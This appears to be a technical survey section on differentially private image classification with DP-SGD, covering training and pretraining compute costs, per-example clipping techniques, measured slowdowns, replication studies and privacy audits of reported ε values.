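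Training only the last layer cannot show how well DP-SGD learns new features, because it leaves the features unchanged. The evidence comes from cases where the pretrained features were weaker. In the Places365 experiment, privately training one block group raised accuracy by about ten points, but accuracy remained far below that of non-private training. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by De and colleagues, training all the layers beat training only the last layer from ε = 2 upwards, with 81.8% accuracy against 77.6% at ε = 8. DP-SGD can therefore improve features when the privacy budget is large enough.

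Private fine-tuning can do much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even when it starts from a strong modern network. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) fine-tunes DINOv3 on medical images and measures AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier 100. The network reached 89.5 without privacy and 77.4 at ε = 7.7. A separate classifier fitted to the privately trained features scored 82.5, against 89.7 for the features trained without privacy. Roughly seven of the twelve lost points came from worse features, and the rest from the noisy final classifier. A network already pretrained on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays, lost only about four points at a similar ε, from 90.0 to 85.8.

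## Measured size and computing cost

Training only the last layer of a large pretrained network takes under an hour on one modern chip, while private training from scratch takes about four months of chip time. The shorter run requires a network already trained on billions of images, and every prediction still uses all of that network's layers.

### How large the networks are

Berrada and colleagues report the parameter counts of the three NFNets in the table below. The other parameter counts and all the FLOP counts are estimates based on the networks' published layer sizes. The FLOP counts treat a multiply-add as one operation.

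| Network and use | All parameters | Trained privately | Image width in pixels | Forward FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet-50, from scratch | 26 million | 26 million | 224 | 4.1 billion |
| NF-ResNet-200, last layer | 65 million | 2 million | 320 | 31 billion |
| NFNet-F0, chest X-rays | 72 million | 72 million | 256 | 12 billion |
| NFNet-F3, last layer | 255 million | 3 million | 320 | 68 billion |
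| ViT-H/14, last layer | 632 million | 1.3 million | 256 | 210 billion |
| NFNet-F7+, last layer | 947 million | a few million | 320 | 135 to 250 billion |

The arithmetic is simplest for ViT-H/14, which has 32 identical blocks that describe each image patch with 1,280 numbers. One block has about 12 × 1,280² ≈ 19.7 million weights, so the blocks hold 629 million of the network's 632 million parameters. Patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 256-pixel image gives 18 × 18 = 324 of them, and the network adds one more token that collects information for the classifier. Each weight in the blocks is used in one multiply-add per token, for a total of 325 × 629 million ≈ 204 billion multiply-adds. Comparing the tokens with one another adds about 9 billion.

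A larger image increases a model's FLOPs but not its parameter count. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues first used 384-pixel images, for which ViT-H/14 needs about 500 billion FLOPs. Switching to 256 pixels more than halved the FLOPs and raised private accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

The FLOPs figure for NFNet-F7+ is a range because Berrada and colleagues say only that the network is twice as deep as NFNet-F3 and slightly wider. Doubling the depth alone gives about 135 billion FLOPs, and scaling FLOPs in proportion to parameters would give about 250 billion.

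The best ImageNet result from 2025 or 2026 described so far is DP-MicroAdam's 38.1% accuracy when training from scratch, achieved with a much smaller network of about three million weights.

### Estimating the cost of a private run

Since training on an image takes about three times the FLOPs of a forward pass, the cost of a private run is about

3F × N × E × K × r,

where F is the forward FLOPs per image, N the number of private images, E the number of epochs (passes through the data), K the number of altered copies of each image, and r the overhead of per-example clipping. The product N × E equals the batch size times the number of steps, which papers report more often. If r is a measured slowdown, the formula gives running time relative to ordinary training instead of FLOPs.

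The chest X-ray experiments by Berrada and colleagues can be used to check the formula. They trained all of NFNet-F0 for 3,000 steps on batches of 4,096 images at ε = 8, and for 2,000 steps on batches of 1,024 without privacy, so the private run processed six times as many images. On a TPUv3, one of Google's AI chips, their code also took about 6.5 times as long per image with DP-SGD. The formula therefore predicts that the private run would take 39 times as long as the ordinary one. The private run actually took about 42 hours, and the ordinary one took about one hour.

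The private run at ε = 0.5 had 188 steps and took three hours, against the 2.4 hours the formula predicts. Stronger privacy took less computing time here because a smaller privacy budget allows fewer noisy steps. De and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the best number of steps grew roughly in proportion to ε, and they used this rule to set the length of their ImageNet fine-tuning runs.

### Why per-example gradients are slow

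Ordinary SGD adds up the batch's gradients as it computes them, so the chip stores only one gradient the size of the network. DP-SGD also needs the length of each image's gradient in order to clip it. The naive method processes the images one at a time. Kurakin and colleagues point out that this loses all the benefit of parallel computation, so a batch of N images takes N times as long.

Another method computes the gradients in parallel and stores them all, which takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of trained parameters (*Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, 2026). At four bytes per number, one gradient takes 0.1 gigabytes for NF-ResNet-50, 1 gigabyte for NFNet-F3 and 3.8 gigabytes for NFNet-F7+. A chip with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 39 NFNet-F3 gradients, even if it stored nothing else.

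Large batches have to be processed on the chip in small pieces. The code by De and colleagues clips and adds up the gradients of each piece, and updates the weights only after the last piece. A batch of 16,384 images therefore needs no more memory than a small one, but takes longer.

The most efficient methods compute the length of each image's gradient without building the gradient. For a fully connected layer, one image's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Its length is therefore the length of a times the length of b. If a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2), the gradient has entries 3, 6, 4 and 8, and its length is √125 ≈ 11.2. Multiplying the lengths of a and b, 5 and √5, gives the same result. For a classifier with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes, the chip stores about 3,000 numbers per image instead of two million.

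Once the gradient lengths are known, the software multiplies each image's loss by its clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients. Kurakin and colleagues state that DP-SGD ideally takes one forward and two backward passes, an overhead of about 1.5. This assumes that all passes take the same amount of computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, the ratio is 5 to 3, or about 1.7.

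*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) traces this approach to a 2015 result by Ian Goodfellow and describes several refinements. Fast gradient clipping uses the two backward passes but still builds each image's gradient one layer at a time, so its memory depends on the largest layer. The largest layer in ViT-H/14 holds about 6.6 million weights, roughly 1% of the network, so this alone cuts gradient memory about a hundredfold.

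Convolutions are harder, because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image. One image's gradient is then a sum of outer products, one for each position. Its squared length is

Σ (aₛ · aₜ)(bₛ · bₜ),

summed over all pairs of positions s and t. Ghost clipping uses this identity and stores tables of dot products between positions instead of gradients. This pays off in the deep layers of a ResNet-50, where an image has 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Each table has 2,401 entries, while the gradient of one deep convolution has 2.4 million. In the early layers it backfires. With 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, a table has almost ten million entries, while the gradient has about 37,000. Mixed ghost clipping picks the smaller option for each layer.

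A further refinement, book-keeping, removes most of the computation in the second backward pass. It keeps the vectors b from the first pass, multiplies them by the clipping factors, and combines them with the stored inputs to get the sum of the clipped gradients.

DP-SGD-JL estimates each gradient's length from k random projections instead of computing it exactly. This saves memory but needs k + 1 forward passes and one backward pass. At k = 10, that takes about 13 times as much computation as a single forward pass, compared with three times for ordinary training.

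### Measured slowdowns

Measured slowdowns are usually larger than the ideal of 1.5 to 1.7 and vary with the network, chip and software. In the table, JAX is Google's library for numerical computing, Opacus is Meta's add-on for private training in PyTorch, and TensorFlow Privacy is Google's older equivalent for TensorFlow. The CIFAR-10 model is a small convolutional network.

| Network and software | Chip | Private time ÷ ordinary time | Measured by |
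|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, JAX | eight V100s | 1.5 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, JAX | eight V100s | 2.0 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Small network on CIFAR-10, JAX | one V100 | 3.8 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Small network on CIFAR-10, Opacus | one V100 | 4.3 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Small network on CIFAR-10, TensorFlow Privacy | one V100 | 10.4 | Kurakin and colleagues |
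| NFNet-F0 on chest X-rays, JAX | TPUv3 | 6.5 | Berrada and colleagues |
| NF-ResNet-50 in batches of 1,024, JAX | TPUv3 | about 9 | De and colleagues |

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) cites earlier work that reports a slowdown of 10 to 30 times per epoch. Among the measurements above, only TensorFlow Privacy reaches that range, so the range probably describes older or less optimized code.

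The ratios for two nearly identical 50-layer ResNets are 1.5 and 9. Both groups used JAX, so the choice of library does not explain the gap. Their chips and network details differ, but neither group isolated the cause. Timing a few steps on the intended hardware is a safer way to plan a private run than relying on a published ratio.

The ratio of private to ordinary training time also depends on how fast ordinary training is. In the CIFAR-10 test, JAX and Opacus have similar ratios, yet a private epoch took 1.47 seconds in JAX and 2.64 in Opacus. JAX was also faster at ordinary training, so the ratios greatly understate its advantage. A private epoch took slightly longer for ResNet-18 than for ResNet-50 (555 against 547 seconds), even though ResNet-18 is smaller. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the type of block in ResNet-18 causes this but did not investigate.

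Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues measured how many images per second each TPUv4 core processed in private fine-tuning, which gives another estimate of the overhead.

| Network | All layers | Last layer only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 170 | 900 | 5.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 25 | 235 | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 12 | 100 | 8.3 |
| ResNet50x4 | 25 | 225 | 9 |
| ResNet152x4 | 3 | 90 | 30 |

Last-layer training here took little more than a forward pass per image. Ordinary training of all layers would take about three times as long as a forward pass, so dividing each ratio by three gives a rough value of r. This value is about 1.8 for ViT-B/16, 2.8 for ViT-H/14 and 10 for ResNet152x4. The overhead generally grew with network size, as expected if memory is the bottleneck, because larger gradients leave room for fewer images at a time.

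*Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) compares newer code on an Nvidia A100. JAX with per-example clipping was always faster than Opacus and fitted more images on the chip at once. Book-keeping with ghost clipping made PyTorch about as fast as this JAX version for up to 32 images at a time, and the JAX version slowed down at 64.

The fastest private code in the comparison was a masked version of DP-SGD in JAX. With independent sampling, the batch size changes from step to step, and JAX must recompile the program for each new array size, which takes time. Masking avoids this by filling the arrays to a fixed size with dummy images and setting their gradients to zero. If the chip processes 64 images at a time and only the last group needs dummies, a batch of about 16,384 images needs at most 63 of them, or less than 0.4%.

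### More epochs

Private runs also need more epochs than ordinary ones. At a fixed ε and batch size, when σ is above about 2, doubling it quadruples the number of steps and therefore the computation. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 and ε = 8, De and colleagues got the best accuracy at σ ≈ 3 and about 2,500 steps. A longer run with more noise was less accurate. On ImageNet, searching for the best σ would have exceeded their computing budget, so they chose a value that kept the run short enough. Berrada and colleagues recommend σ close to 2 as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

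Large batches also increase the computation needed. On CIFAR-10, once batches passed a certain size, the best number of epochs rose in proportion to batch size, so each further gain in accuracy took more computation than the last. De and colleagues advise people with limited computing resources to use moderate batches, about 2,048 for CIFAR-10.

The private fine-tuning run on Places365 is an extreme case. It trained all layers of a pretrained NF-ResNet-50 for about 224,000 steps on batches of 4,096, or roughly 510 epochs. The non-private run needed fewer than five. The private run processed 109 times as many images, and with a ninefold slowdown per image it would take close to a thousand times as long. Its accuracy was only 1.9 points below the non-private run's.

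Berrada and colleagues later privately trained all of NFNet-F3 on the same dataset for 1,000 steps with batches of 131,072, or about 73 epochs. NFNet-F3 needs about eight times as many FLOPs per image as the earlier network, but the run processed only a seventh as many images, so the two runs used roughly the same number of FLOPs. The later run was about three points more accurate, so with these pretrained networks, training a bigger network for fewer epochs was a better use of the same computation.

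### Training NF-ResNet-50 from scratch

The 32.4% run by De and colleagues took 71,589 steps with batches of 16,384 images, or about 920 epochs. It used four copies of each image, so the network processed 4.7 billion copies in total. At 3 × 4.1 billion FLOPs per copy, this comes to about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs before any overhead for clipping. An ordinary 90-epoch run takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly one fortieth as many.

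The measured difference is also large. Sander and colleagues report a private training run of four days on 32 A100s, or 3,072 chip-hours. Based on the epoch times of Kurakin and colleagues, 90 ordinary epochs of ResNet-50 take about 73 chip-hours on V100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chips. The private run took 42 times as many hours on newer chips. Each A100 processed about 420 image copies per second under DP-SGD, about as many as a V100 does in ordinary training.

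At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one such run costs about $6,000. A university group or small company can pay for one run, but searching fifty settings would cost about $300,000, so cheaper search methods like TAN matter.

Good settings matter more than extra computation at this scale. The 39.2% run by Sander and colleagues also processed 4.7 billion copies, so it was almost seven points more accurate for the same number of FLOPs. Their 36.1% run processed twice as many copies.

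### Training the last layer of NFNet-F3 with stored features

When only the last layer is trained, without random crops or flips, the frozen network produces the same features for an image every time. De and colleagues therefore ran the network once on each image, stored the features on disk, and trained the classifier on them.

The cost has two parts. The first is one forward pass over 1.27 million images, at 68 billion FLOPs each:

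1.27 million × 68 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

The second part of the computation is the private training, which took 1,000 steps on batches of 262,144 stored feature vectors. That is about 206 epochs, or 262 million vectors counting repeats. NFNet-F3 produces 3,072 features per image, so the classifier has about 3.1 million weights. Processing each vector takes one multiply-add per weight to compute the scores and another to compute the gradient, about 6.1 million in all. The total is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 2% of the FLOPs used to compute the features.

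The whole job takes about 8.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, around 650 times fewer than the from-scratch run. A chip that sustains 30 trillion multiply-adds per second, roughly a fifth of an A100's theoretical peak, would finish in about 50 minutes. The stored features take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. Anyone with the pretrained weights and one good graphics card can run the job.

Without stored features, the frozen network would have to process every image in every batch, increasing computation about 200-fold. Clipping adds almost no computation either way, because the norm of each last-layer gradient can be computed from two small vectors. Storing the individual gradients of one batch would take over 3,000 gigabytes, so computing the norms without storing the gradients is essential at this batch size.

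Counting epochs can therefore be misleading. For NF-ResNet-200, De and colleagues trained the last layer for 4,000 steps, roughly 800 epochs, and describe this as far more than is usual without privacy. But those epochs only train a small classifier, and together they take about a tenth as many FLOPs as the single pass that computes the features. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues trained ViT-H/14's last layer in one step and one epoch, but the job takes about three times as many FLOPs as the 206 epochs on NFNet-F3's features because ViT-H/14's forward pass takes about 210 billion FLOPs per image.

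Stored features also make it faster to try other settings. After the first pass, another run with a different learning rate takes about a minute of arithmetic on the same chip, so the privacy budget limits such searches more than computing time does. The covariance matrix that DP-FC uses needs about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs for 3,072 features, far less than the feature pass.

When the private images are less like the pretraining set and training all layers works better, training needs about as much compute as the X-ray runs, which took tens of TPU hours at ε = 8. A hospital or research group can still afford that, and it is much less compute than training from scratch on ImageNet requires.

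### Pretraining NFNet-F3

In its two passes over JFT-4B, NFNet-F3 saw eight billion images, as many as in about 6,300 epochs of ImageNet. Berrada and colleagues report pretraining at 320 pixels, which gives

3 × 68 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

De and colleagues describe a procedure with 224-pixel images, which would halve the figure. Pretraining thus took between 9,000 and 19,000 times as many FLOPs as the private stage. On chips that sustain 30 trillion multiply-adds per second, pretraining would take 7,000 to 15,000 chip-hours, or five to ten days on 64 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $15,000 to $30,000.

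Well-funded laboratories and many companies could pay this cost, but the data are harder to get. Four billion images at 100 kilobytes each take up 400 terabytes, and someone has to collect and label them and remove every copy of the private images. Berrada and colleagues also used a pretrained network to compare images and catch near-copies that a simple match would miss.

The record network, NFNet-F7+, needed still more computation. Its pretraining made four passes over JFT-4B, or 16 billion images, and used between 6 × 10²¹ and 12 × 10²¹ FLOPs. On the same chips, that is about 60,000 to 110,000 chip-hours. Training its last layer privately would take only two or three hours on one chip, including the feature pass. Reporting the private stage alone would therefore omit nearly all the computation behind the 88.5% result, which depends on the most compute-intensive pretraining of any convolutional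 network in the table.

One pretrained network can serve hundreds of private datasets, so developers can divide the pretraining computation among many tasks. Even across a thousand tasks, each task's share of NFNet-F3's pretraining would take 9 to 19 times as much computation as training that task's last layer.

Berrada and colleagues also pretrained NFNet-F3 on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, an option for people without access to JFT. Training for 80 epochs at 224 pixels takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a fifteenth of the larger JFT estimate. It would take about 1,000 chip-hours, compared with 3,072 for one private run of NF-ResNet-50 from scratch. They have published the resulting weights, so others can skip this pretraining, except in tests on ImageNet itself, because ImageNet-21K contains it. On Places365, the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K was only 1.6 points less accurate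 than the one pretrained on JFT.

### Running the finished model

DP-SGD affects only the values of the weights, so a privately trained NFNet-F3 needs the same memory and FLOPs per image as an ordinary one. The extra memory and computation come from choosing a large network to make up for the noise added in training.

Classifying one image takes about 68 billion FLOPs with NFNet-F3, 17 times as many as with ResNet-50 on a 224-pixel image. NFNet-F7+ takes 33 to 60 times as many as ResNet-50. At four bytes per weight, the weights of ResNet-50 take up 0.1 gigabytes of memory, those of NFNet-F3 about 1 gigabyte, and those of NFNet-F7+ about 3.8 gigabytes.

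A service that classifies a million photographs a day with NFNet-F3 uses about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs daily, so by the end of its second day it will have used more computation on predictions than the private training did. Matching the computation used in pretraining would take 12 to 24 billion photographs, or at least 32 years at that rate. For a small user who downloads the network, predictions therefore take the most computation, while for the developer pretraining may still take more.

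If a network is too large to run on a phone or a clinic's computer, users have to send their images to a server. The differential privacy guarantee does not protect these images, because it covers only the training images. One remedy is to train a small network to imitate the large private one on public images. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the guarantee. Each prediction also takes less computation, though the small network may be less accurate.

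## Repeat experiments, privacy audits and accounting checks

Researchers check the accuracy of a privately trained model by training it again. They check its ε by reviewing the proof, code and data, or by attacking trained models to measure how much information leaks. The accuracies have mostly held up, but the values of ε are less reliable because several groups, including De and colleagues, calculated them for a batch sampling method that their code did not use.

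### Eleven techniques trained again

Bao and Bindschaedler picked 11 techniques whose inventors claimed record accuracy, and repeated the experiments. In the original settings, all 11 gave results consistent with the published ones. When Bao and Bindschaedler changed the dataset, the network or the privacy budget, they counted seven techniques that kept their full advantage. Most of the from-scratch runs trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, three times per setting, and no run of any kind used ImageNet.

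| Technique | Held up | What the repeat found |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches with more noise | yes | 68.9% on CIFAR-10 against a published 70.1% |
| Normalization after the activation function | yes | 74.1% against 65.7% for the usual order |
| Several altered copies of each image | yes | 6.1 points gained at ε = 8, but 0.2 at ε = 0.1 |
| Mixing an image's altered copies (DP-Mix) | yes | 0.7 points more than copies alone |
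| Handcrafted features | yes | best at ε = 1 and 2, well behind at ε = 8 |
| Pretraining on random processes | yes | 72.5% at ε = 1 against a published 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning the classifier, the normalization layers and 1% of the convolution weights | yes | far behind last-layer training on three datasets |
| An extra normalization layer after each block | no | one point gained, then lost with the better layer order |
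| Mixed ghost clipping | no | no significant gain |
| Clipping without a threshold | no | same accuracy as ordinary clipping |
| Fine-tuning the first and last layers | no | no better than the last layer alone |

The count of seven is a little generous. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, fine-tuning 1% of the convolution weights reached 42.6% accuracy, while training only the last layer reached 80.7%. Bao is also an inventor of DP-Mix.

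Mixed ghost clipping calculates the same clipped gradients as ordinary clipping with less memory, so it should not change accuracy. Yet one vision transformer scored 95.1% with it and 97.3% with ordinary clipping. The gap is more likely due to differences between the two programs than to the clipping itself. The 97.3% was an unintended new record for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

Gains from different techniques are rarely additive. The better layer order added 2.4 points on its own but only 0.3 when training already used several copies of each image. Large batches and extra image copies, which the best from-scratch ImageNet recipes rely on, both held up in repeat experiments.

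### Why a single run is weak evidence

Privacy noise makes training less repeatable. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The accuracy gap between the best and worst runs was 3.6 percentage points without privacy, 4.5 at ε = 8 and 5.6 at ε = 4. If each method is run only once, a technique that has no effect could therefore appear to raise accuracy by several points.

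Accuracy varies much less between seeds with fine-tuning. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.05 points at ε = 8, compared with 0.93 for the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch. If the same holds on ImageNet, the single-seed accuracies from private fine-tuning are more reliable than the single-seed 32.4% from training from scratch.

To separate gains from luck, Bao and Bindschaedler use a paired t-test. They match each run of the new method with a run of the old one in the same setting and take the difference in accuracy. With n pairs,

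t = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n).

The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Suppose three pairs show gains of 1, 2 and 3 points. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and t is about 3.5. With only three pairs, p falls below 0.05 only if t exceeds 4.3, so the result is not significant even though all three pairs show a gain.

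In their own comparison, handcrafted features beat the recipe by De and colleagues at ε = 1 by 60.9% to 56.8%, with p = 0.002. At ε = 4 the gap was 0.3 points with p = 0.24, so three runs were too few to distinguish the methods. Detecting a small real gain takes many more runs. Their rule of thumb is 16/d² runs, where d is the gain divided by the standard deviation between runs. For d = 0.44, the value they measured for mixed ghost clipping on one network, that is about 83 runs.

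The t-test can still indicate a false improvement when a researcher selects the best runs. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who trains one method ten times, presents the best three runs as a new method, and compares them with three random runs of the same method. At ε = 0.5, the t-test indicated an improvement in 19% of the trials. A common informal rule, which requires only that the two averages differ by more than their standard deviations combined, indicated one in 40%.

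Choosing a lucky seed also breaks the privacy guarantee. The seed determines the noise, so an attacker who can work out how the researcher chose it is less uncertain about the noise than the proof assumes.

### How an audit measures ε

A privacy audit is an attack whose success rate gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor trains many models on a dataset and many more on the same dataset plus one extra record, often called a canary. An attacker then guesses, for each model, whether the canary was in the training set. If the attacker detects the canary in a share TPR of the models that had it, and wrongly reports it in a share FPR of those that did not, then any valid guarantee must satisfy

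ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attack that finds 30% of canaries with a 5% false-alarm rate shows that ε is at least ln 6 ≈ 1.8. If the stated ε is 1, the proof or the code is wrong.

Auditors use cautious estimates of both rates so that an apparent violation is unlikely to be due to chance, but this makes large values of ε hard to confirm. After n trials without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Even with a perfect attack, the lower bound on ε is then at most about ln(n/3), so confirming ε = 8 takes about 9,000 models trained without the canary.

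De and colleagues audited their code this way in 2022. They trained LeNet, a small early image network, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a blank image as the canary. For each setting they trained 500,000 models with the canary and 500,000 without it. The attacker looked at the final model's loss on the blank image. At a stated ε of 8, the lower bound on ε was 2.15 with 60,000 training images and 4.33 with 100 training images.

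They found no violation but note that one could still exist. The audit left out the augmented copies, except in one extra test at ε = 1, where using 16 copies per image hardly changed the bound. The simulated attacker also saw only the finished model's loss, while the guarantee has to hold against someone who sees every update.

### Shuffled batches

The privacy accountant used by De and colleagues assumes that each training step draws every image independently with a fixed probability, but their code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches, so each image appears once per epoch. They disclose this in an appendix and note that other software does the same. Shuffling suits chips and data pipelines designed for batches of equal size.

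The difference matters because batches of equal size help an attacker. Suppose batches hold 100 images, the target image has a clipped gradient of +1, and every other image has −1. Before noise, the gradients in a batch without the target add up to −100. The batch with the target adds up to −98, or −99 if the software replaces the target with a blank record whose gradient is zero. With shuffling, the attacker knows that all the other batches add up to exactly −100, which makes the odd batch easier to find. Independent sampling makes batch sizes, and therefore the sums, vary by about ten in either direction, which hides a shift of one or two.

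*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much ε can differ between independent sampling and shuffling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives almost the same ε as shuffling. At σ = 1.3, ε is 0.031 with independent sampling and 0.26 with shuffling. These are worst cases for a simplified version of DP-SGD.

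Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) then audited shuffling with stronger attackers in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. They tested 101 combinations of noise, batch size and epochs from the paper by De and colleagues and from one on language models, and found leakage substantially above the calculated ε in two-thirds of them. Borja Balle and Jamie Hayes worked on both this audit and the paper by De and colleagues. The table compares the results with those of the earlier audit.

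| Training run | What the attacker controls or sees | Stated ε | Lower bound from audit | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 60,000 digits | final loss on one planted image | 8 | 2.15 | De and colleagues |
| LeNet, 10,000 clothing images, batches of 100 | one planted gradient per batch, every update | 4 | 5.78 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Same, batches of 1,000 | same | 1 | 0.96 | Annamalai and colleagues |
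| De's CIFAR-10 settings, simulated | all gradients, every update | 6.24 | 6.39 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| De's Places365 settings, simulated | all gradients, every update | 7.53 | 13.54 | Annamalai and colleagues |

The Places365 run trained a whole NF-ResNet-50 for about 510 epochs, and De and colleagues reported it as ε = 8 at a smaller δ. The audit simulated the run's noise and batches without training the network, and it let the attacker set every gradient, which would ruin a real model. With ordinary training images and one planted gradient, the measured leakage stayed below the stated ε in every setting tested. A realistic attacker may therefore gain little from the shuffling, but differential privacy is meant to protect against the worst-case attacker.

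The gap probably affects the ImageNet results less. It was generally larger with little noise and many batches per epoch, and the largest last-layer runs by De and colleagues used σ = 9.1 and about five batches per epoch. Even the CIFAR-10 settings, with less noise (σ = 3) and more batches (11 per epoch), showed a gap of only 2%. Annamalai and colleagues also do not list ImageNet among the datasets where they found appreciable gaps. The from-scratch ImageNet run had less noise than the last-layer runs and about 78 batches per epoch, so its ε of 8 is less certain. The single-step method by Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues and the DP-FC method by Mehta, Krichene and colleagues use every image at every step, so sampling cannot affect their guarantees.

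Some pipelines shuffle a large dataset only within a small buffer, or form the batches first and then shuffle their order. In audits at a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 for the first shortcut and at least 1.00 for the second.

Independent sampling is now practical at scale. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bounds for shuffling to several epochs and built a massively parallel pipeline that samples independently. The masked version of DP-SGD described in the previous section also samples independently, using dummy images. However, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves worst-case limits for shuffling that also apply to independent sampling, up to constant factors.

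### Dividing by the batch size

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports another mismatch between the usual privacy proof and training software. The proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but the software divides that sum by a batch size. If this divisor depends on the number of images in the dataset, adding one image makes the divisor slightly larger and shrinks the noise in every coordinate. The change is too small to detect in one coordinate, but an attacker can detect it by combining millions of them.

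An audit of four published methods on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of clothing images found that all four leaked more than the usual proof allows. Three of the four use Opacus. The leakage grew with the number of coordinates. The audit covered only small datasets because tight audits of large ones take too much computation. The same paper lists DiSK, the Kalman-filter method with a 36.89% ImageNet result, among the methods whose proofs leave out the division.

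How much this matters for ImageNet depends on the code. One image in 1.28 million changes the divisor by less than a millionth. By a rough calculation, an attacker who knew all the gradients would need roughly 8 × 10¹¹ noisy coordinates to detect the change. A last-layer run of 4,000 steps releases about 8 × 10⁹, while the from-scratch run releases about 2 × 10¹², which would be enough. De and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by a batch size fixed in advance, which reveals nothing about the data because it does not depend on the data. Other software can do the same.

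### Uncounted tuning and different accountants

De and colleagues left their tuning runs out of ε. The approximation by Sander and colleagues suggests how much those runs could add, with an ε of about 8.6 for one ImageNet last-layer run and about 34 for ten together. Publishing only the best run reveals less than publishing all ten, so the true ε for a ten-run search would lie between the two. Bao and Bindschaedler expect that counting the search would lower reported accuracies. In their checklist, they nevertheless credit De and colleagues with accounting for it, which contradicts a footnote in De and colleagues' paper.

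The choice of accountant matters less as the noise increases. For the σ = 0.5 example above, with independent sampling, Chua and colleagues got a bound of 3.43 from a Rényi accountant, the type De and colleagues used, and 1.96 from a newer one that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss. For the ImageNet last-layer run with σ = 9.1, converting μ ≈ 1.43 directly gives ε ≈ 7.5, compared with 8 from the Rényi accountant.

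A newer accountant therefore lets researchers add slightly less noise at the same stated ε, which raises accuracy a little. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that this gain can be mistaken for an improvement in the training method, and recommend that all new work use exact accountants.

### ImageNet photographs left in JFT

The most serious known error in the ImageNet results was in the pretraining data, not the training code. De and colleagues meant to remove every copy of an ImageNet photograph from JFT-300M before pretraining, but in an early version of the work they removed only copies of the validation images and left in copies of the training images.

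Removing the validation images prevents inflated accuracy, because a network can score too well on images it was trained on. The privacy guarantee depends on removing the training images, because the stated ε did not hold for any that remained.

De and colleagues repeated the experiments after removing copies of ImageNet and Places365 images from JFT, and several results improved. They think the cleaning also removed low-quality images. Because accuracy did not fall, looking for suspiciously good scores would not have revealed the duplicates. An audit of DP-SGD would also have missed them, because the leak happened before private training began.

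### What the tightest audits leave open

Audits can produce estimates close to the stated ε when the attacker is strong enough. According to Annamalai and colleagues, earlier work obtained tight estimates for DP-SGD with independent sampling, even on ordinary datasets and with few training runs.

Audit results depend heavily on the set-up, so a low result can reflect either strong privacy or a weak test. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proposes a defence that scores training examples. On MNIST with a blank canary, the defence changed the lower bound on privacy loss under both independent sampling and shuffling. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the lower bound ranged from 0 to 1.37 when only the scoring function changed, while test accuracy stayed near 71%.

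All of these audits used small networks or simulations. An audit needs thousands of trained models, which is infeasible for from-scratch ImageNet training at about 3,000 chip-hours per run. It is feasible for last-layer training, where one private run on stored features takes about a minute of arithmetic on one chip, so 9,000 runs with the canary and 9,000 without it would take about two weeks. None of the groups behind the leading results has reported such an audit.

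### Which results outsiders can repeat

| Result on ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on texture-trained features, Tang and colleagues | 39.4% | public code, about five chip-hours |
| NF-ResNet-50 from scratch, Sander and colleagues | 39.2% | public code, about 3,000 chip-hours |
| ResNet-18 from Places365, Kurakin and colleagues | 47.9% | public images, new pretraining |
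| ViT-B/16 from ImageNet-21K, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues | 77.1% | public images, overlap removal, new pretraining |
| NFNet-F3 from JFT-4B, De and colleagues | 86.7% | JFT, which Google has not released |
| NFNet-F7+ from JFT-4B, Berrada and colleagues | 88.5% | JFT |

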